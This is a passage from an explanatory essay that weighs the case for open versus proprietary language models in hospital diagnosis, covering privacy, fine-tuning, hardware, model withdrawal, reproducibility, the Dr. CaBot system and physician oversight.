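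There is less evidence on open models at this stage. Rao and colleagues included two, DeepSeek V3 and R1, and both ranked in the middle. The models they name in the top group, Grok 4, GPT-5, GPT-4.5, Claude 4.5 Opus and two Gemini 3.0 models, are all proprietary, but so are those in the bottom group, which includes GPT-4o. An open model did better on Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, which ranks models given only the information from a patient's intake. Llama 4 Maverick came second on the first version, behind GPT-5.2. A company leaderboard is weak evidence, and Cortico Health has since changed the test.

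## Manrai's arguments for open models and the replies

A hospital may reasonably choose an open model that is less accurate than the best proprietary ones if it has other advantages. Manrai, Buckley and Rodman named several such advantages when the Llama study came out, but their experiment didn't test any of them. Its cases were already published, so there was no privacy to protect, and nobody connected Llama to a hospital's records. The study showed that an open model might be accurate enough to be worth the effort of adopting.

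### Privacy

Manrai told The Harvard Crimson that with open models "you can bring the model to the data" instead of sending the data to the model. He said medical researchers had struggled to use GPT-4 in the real world because of patient privacy concerns, and he expected open models to make many new studies and trials possible.

When a doctor uses a proprietary model, hospital software copies text from the patient's record, encrypts it and sends it to the vendor's computers. The vendor has to decrypt the text before the model can process it, and may keep a copy for a time, depending on the contract. If the hospital runs an open model on its own server, the text stays on the hospital's internal network. A hospital can also run an open model on computers rented from a cloud company, in which case the text leaves the hospital but never reaches the model's developer.

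Hospitals can often legally send patient records to a vendor. The main US health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), lets a hospital share patient data with a company that signs a business associate agreement. This contract limits what the company may do with the data and requires it to protect the data and report breaches. OpenAI and Microsoft offer these agreements to business customers.

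In a pilot that began before Meta released Llama 3.1, Stanford used GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, and staff reviewed the drafts. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist of Stanford Health Care, described the pilot on NEJM AI Grand Rounds (2024), a podcast that Manrai hosts with Andrew Beam. Shah said that it hadn't reduced the amount of work much but that the staff felt happier and more supported.

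A business associate agreement covers only what the hospital has arranged, not a doctor who pastes notes into a personal chatbot account. HIPAA generally doesn't protect records that patients upload themselves. In Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026), Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen explains the new risks of sharing one's medical records with AI.

Buckley also made a privacy argument. He told Gaige that there is something "fundamentally different about data leaving the hospital", even when a trusted organisation receives them, and that hospital administrators would therefore tend to prefer open models. His prediction about administrators may well be right, but local servers have their own risks, such as ransomware and staff who look up records they have no reason to see. A small hospital may also protect its server less well than a large cloud company would.

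In *Making content about AI in medicine more accessible*, an article for the American Medical Association, Zarefsky (2025) overstates the study's conclusion. Zarefsky writes that a hospital could adapt an open model on site and "not worry about privacy concerns" linked to certain better-known models. *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs*, which tested 16 models on 1,933 radiology cases, is more balanced. It states that both open and proprietary models can address privacy concerns, through local or cloud deployment.

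The privacy argument is strongest when a contract with a vendor wouldn't help, as with the Beth Israel Deaconess records that Hager and colleagues used. A US hospital that can sign a business associate agreement gains less from running the model locally, since doing so means it has to trust one fewer company.

### Fine-tuning on local data

The case for local control comes mainly from Rodman and Buckley. Rodman told Gaige that open models could give physicians and health systems "much more control on how these technologies are used". Buckley saw the "key" advantage as hospitals' ability to fine-tune a model on their own data, and he suggested to the Crimson that a hospital might adapt one to its patient population.

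To do this, staff collect examples that pair an input with the output they want, such as admission notes with the diagnosis doctors later confirmed. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so its answers move closer to the examples. A hospital with many tuberculosis patients might end up with a model that ranks tuberculosis higher.

Six months after the Llama study, Buckley and Manrai were less enthusiastic about fine-tuning. In a paper on a century of cases, they and their colleagues concluded that "advances in model scale" improve performance on medical tasks more than medical fine-tuning or clever prompts do. They noted that GPT-3.5 solved 44% of the hospital cases and o3 solved 84%, with no additional clinical fine-tuning.

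This shows that a model can do very well without medical fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that scale was the cause. OpenAI hasn't published the size of o3 or GPT-3.5, and the two also differ in their training data and in o3's training to reason at length. The paper gives reasoning some of the credit. Llama 3.1 405B is also a very large model, but it scored only 58%.

Munim and colleagues tested fine-tuning directly by comparing models before and after it on radiology cases. The two models they fine-tuned gained about 4 and 6 percentage points, which is useful on a narrow task. Buckley's two positions are compatible if fine-tuning helps with local tasks while general progress explains most of the improvement on hard diagnoses. But a hospital that mainly wants better diagnoses would probably gain more from switching to a newer model, and it would have to repeat any fine-tuning after each switch.

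A hospital's own records may also be poor training data. Shah argued on the podcast that nobody should expect a model to summarise a patient's record well if it has never seen one. One of the hosts replied that records exist primarily for billing and are sometimes only loosely related to the patient's condition. Shah accepted this and suggested training on selected good records, to teach "care as it should be, not care as it is". Experts would have to spend time selecting them. A fine-tuned model can also reproduce passages from its training records, so the hospital has to guard the model's new parameters as carefully as the records.

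### Hardware and upkeep

Llama 3.1 405B is hard to run because a computer has to hold all 405 billion parameters in fast memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, that takes 810 gigabytes (GB). Storing each parameter less precisely saves memory, usually at a small cost in accuracy. The leading data-centre graphics cards of 2024 typically had 80 GB each:

| Bytes per parameter | Memory for the parameters | 80 GB cards needed |
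| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 810 GB | 11 |
| 1 | 405 GB | 6 |
| 0.5 | about 203 GB | 3 |

These cards usually come eight to a server, which gives 640 GB of memory. The full-precision model therefore needs two servers, while the one-byte version fits on one. Each server costs a few hundred thousand dollars.

The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Llama uses about half a megabyte per token (a word or part of a word). A case write-up of a few thousand tokens adds only a couple of gigabytes, but a long patient record that fills the model's limit of 128,000 tokens adds about 66 GB. Each doctor using the model at the same time needs separate memory.

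Fine-tuning takes far more memory. The standard method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, because it also keeps track of how each parameter is changing. For this model, that is about 6,500 GB, or 81 cards. Methods that need less memory leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. Most hospitals that fine-tuned a model this large would have to use one of these methods.

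Hardware is much less of an obstacle with newer models. Gemma 4 31B, which came within a few points of the proprietary models on radiology cases, needs 62 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter and fits on one GPU. A hospital can now run a good model on a single workstation, although nobody has yet shown how well a model this small handles the CPC cases.

Whether an open model is cheaper depends on how much the hospital uses it. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* reports that DeepSeek-R1 and a GPT-4o-based reasoning model each diagnosed 30 of 47 cases correctly, and it describes open models as more cost-effective. But a local server costs nearly as much when it is idle as when it is busy, while vendors usually charge for the amount of text processed, so a hospital with few queries may pay less for a proprietary service.

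A hospital that runs an open model also has to pay staff to set it up and maintain it. They have to write software that finds the relevant notes and test results and shows doctors the answer, and they have to fix the system when it fails. Shah called the engineering work needed to get an open model running "significant" and thought it was one reason researchers experimented more with GPT.

Hospitals in China began installing DeepSeek's open models on their own servers in early 2025, which shows that local installation is practical but not that it improves care.

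### Models that change or disappear

A hospital that downloads Llama can keep the same parameters for as long as it likes, whereas a vendor can alter or withdraw a proprietary model. Researchers often count this in favour of open models, because others can repeat a test on the same model. Manrai doesn't make this argument in his comments to Gaige or the Crimson, and it isn't in Buckley and colleagues' paper on Llama.

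Manrai has a long-standing interest in reproducibility, which his biography on NEJM Group's *NEJM AI Grand Rounds* page lists among his research group's focus areas. His closest statement on the subject predates GPT-4. In *Challenges to the Reproducibility of Machine Learning Models in Health Care*, Beam, Manrai and Ghassemi (2020) call a study reproducible if an independent group can get the same result from the original data and code, and replicable if such a group reaches the same conclusion with new data. They write that, at a minimum, a model should be reproduced before it is used on patients.

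In their 2020 article, Beam and colleagues were mainly concerned with training, which involves random choices. In one study they cite, changing the number that starts the random-number generator could inflate a model's apparent performance as much as twofold. Retraining one of the large language models of the time would have cost an estimated $1 million to $3.2 million. They hoped technology companies would supply finished base models, so that researchers would only have to reproduce the cheaper medical applications built on them. Meta has done roughly this with Llama. The article doesn't discuss what happens if a company withdraws its base model.

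OpenAI has since done so with several models from these studies. A list on its developer forum, *Deprecation notice*, gives 26 March 2026 as the shutoff date for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is probably close to the one Kanjee and colleagues tested. OpenAI explains that other software can no longer use a model through its standard API once the model has been shut down. According to *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* (2026), the rest of the GPT-4 line was due to follow later in the year.

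Researchers can therefore no longer use OpenAI's standard service to get GPT-4's score on the 22 new cases, the most useful number missing from the Llama study. They could still test Llama on them. The forum list also gives 28 July 2025 as the shutoff date for o1-preview, more than eight months before *Science* published Brodeur and colleagues' study of the model.

OpenAI warns customers before it withdraws models. In June 2026 it gave developers six months' notice that it would remove some older image models, according to its *Deprecations* page. Six months is short for medical research, since Buckley and his co-authors took seven months between testing Llama and publishing. Microsoft also offers OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud service, and retires them on a separate schedule, so a withdrawn version may remain available there for longer.

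A proprietary model's results can also change while it is still available. Researchers at Mass General Brigham repeatedly ran a GPT-4-based system on the same 72 articles and compared its assessments with those of expert geneticists. Its performance drifted over time, and its results differed between consecutive runs. A hospital can prevent drift by downloading a model and keeping its software and settings unchanged. Consecutive runs can still differ, because LLMs usually choose each word partly at random. Even without that randomness, rounding differences between graphics cards can change a word and everything after it.

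CareChronicle's *Full AI Communism* (2026), a newsletter commentary on proposals to restrict open models, applies the argument to hospitals, holding that overseeing AI in health care requires being able to run the model that the hospital tested and approved. This seems right for any use where a change in the model could affect patients. A proprietary service can come close by letting customers choose a dated version, but only until the provider shuts that version down.

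The term "open-source" needs checking in this debate. *Performance of Large Language Models on Cognitive Aptitude Testing*, a study using the German medical school admission test, credits open models with advantages in transparency and reproducibility, but its leading example is Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba released only as a service. Alibaba can therefore withdraw the model, just as OpenAI can withdraw its own.

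### What a fixed model leaves unsettled

Reproducing the 2025 study requires the cases as well as Llama's parameters. The cases are under copyright, and Buckley and colleagues needed written permission from the Massachusetts Medical Society to use them. Another research team's *MI-CLAIM checklist for generative AI clinical studies* notes that researchers can download the journal's cases but can't redistribute them. For CPC-Bench, Buckley, Manrai and their colleagues planned to release 100 diagnostic cases and keep the full set of 377 for a private leaderboard. Outsiders can submit a model to the leaderboard but can't run the whole test themselves.

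Human grading is also hard to repeat. Anyone with the prompt and the cases can have Llama produce new lists, but different physicians may score them differently, as Crowe and Rodman sometimes did. CPC-Bench's automatic grader, GPT-4.1, is more consistent but proprietary, and developers expect OpenAI to shut it down in January 2027. After that, outsiders may be unable to run the grader, even to score an open model.

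Meta's undisclosed training data is a smaller problem than it was in 2024 because Llama hasn't changed, so every case published since the end of 2023 is new to it. At the journal's usual rate of about three diagnostic cases a month, there should now be around 110 of these, five times as many as Buckley and colleagues had. Anyone with the hardware and permission to use the cases could run a much better check for memorisation. This is probably the best scientific argument for open models, but it depends on someone keeping the old versions.

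Some researchers think exact reruns are the wrong goal. The preprint *AI Cannot Be Reproduced* argues instead for detailed logs of the model and version, the inputs and settings, and who was responsible for overseeing its use. Logs are better for investigating a mistake with a particular patient, since the investigation depends on what the doctor saw. They can't show how the same model would have done on a different patient, so researchers need both logs and reruns.

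### Dr. CaBot

Manrai's own group built its best-known diagnostic system, Dr. CaBot, on OpenAI's o3, a proprietary model. Dr. CaBot, introduced alongside CPC-Bench, writes a differential diagnosis in the style of the hospital's expert discussants and presents it in a narrated slide video. For each case, the system finds the two most similar case presentations among more than 6,000 earlier conferences and gives o3 the experts' discussions of them as examples of style. o3 can then search an index of clinical papers up to 25 times. About 1.6 million of the indexed papers have abstracts. The system also uses OpenAI models to build the search index and generate the narration.

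CaBot's use of o3 is consistent with the case for open models in hospitals. CaBot works on published cases, so the privacy argument doesn't apply, and o3 was far ahead of Llama on CPC-Bench, which made it a sensible choice for a research demonstration. But the choice suggests that even researchers who favour open models may value accuracy more than control when privacy isn't at stake.

That choice may soon cause problems for the group. According to *The change, and the date that matters* (2026), OpenAI will remove the April 2025 version of o3 from its API on 11 December 2026. CaBot will then need another model or another host, and its published results will be for a system that most outsiders can't run. If the group had built CaBot on an open model, it would probably have been less accurate, but they could have kept it running unchanged.

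### Competition

Manrai told Gaige that it was "stunning" how quickly Llama had caught up, and that patients, care providers and hospitals "stand to gain from this competition". The usual reasoning is that a hospital with a good alternative can bargain over price and leave a vendor that treats it badly. The study compared only accuracy, so it can't show whether this happens. Switching also costs money once a hospital has connected a model to its records.

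Shah had already put the worry about dependence more sharply, asking on the podcast why health care should "be hostage" to technology companies with closed models. When one of the hosts asked how nervous people should be about an AI industry dominated by two large companies, Shah said they should be very nervous. He proposed that ten health systems and the top five medical publishers pool their data to train a public model. The host doubted that anyone could organise this, and compared it to a large particle physics project.

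Llama gives hospitals much less independence than Shah's public model, because they got it only when Meta chose to publish it. One of the hosts said at the time that serious open alternatives existed largely because of Meta. Hospitals now have more choice, since OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek all publish open models. These companies could stop releasing new models, but a hospital would still have the ones it had already downloaded.

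### Physicians as a check

Both Manrai and Buckley want doctors to stay closely involved. Manrai told Gaige that AI tools could be "invaluable copilots for busy clinicians", but that physicians must help drive the work so that the tools suit them. Buckley told the Crimson, "These results are only trustworthy when you can have them assessed by physicians."

This applies equally to open and proprietary models. Such checking is harder in a clinic than in a study, because Crowe and Rodman had the final diagnosis when they graded Llama's lists, and a doctor with a new patient doesn't. The doctor can reject an absurd suggestion and order a test for a plausible one, but often can't tell that the right disease is missing from the list.

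Good writing can make a system's answers even harder for doctors to check. In the CaBot study, physicians read discussions by CaBot and by the hospital's experts without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 trials, below the 31 expected from guessing, and on average they rated the quality of CaBot's discussions higher.
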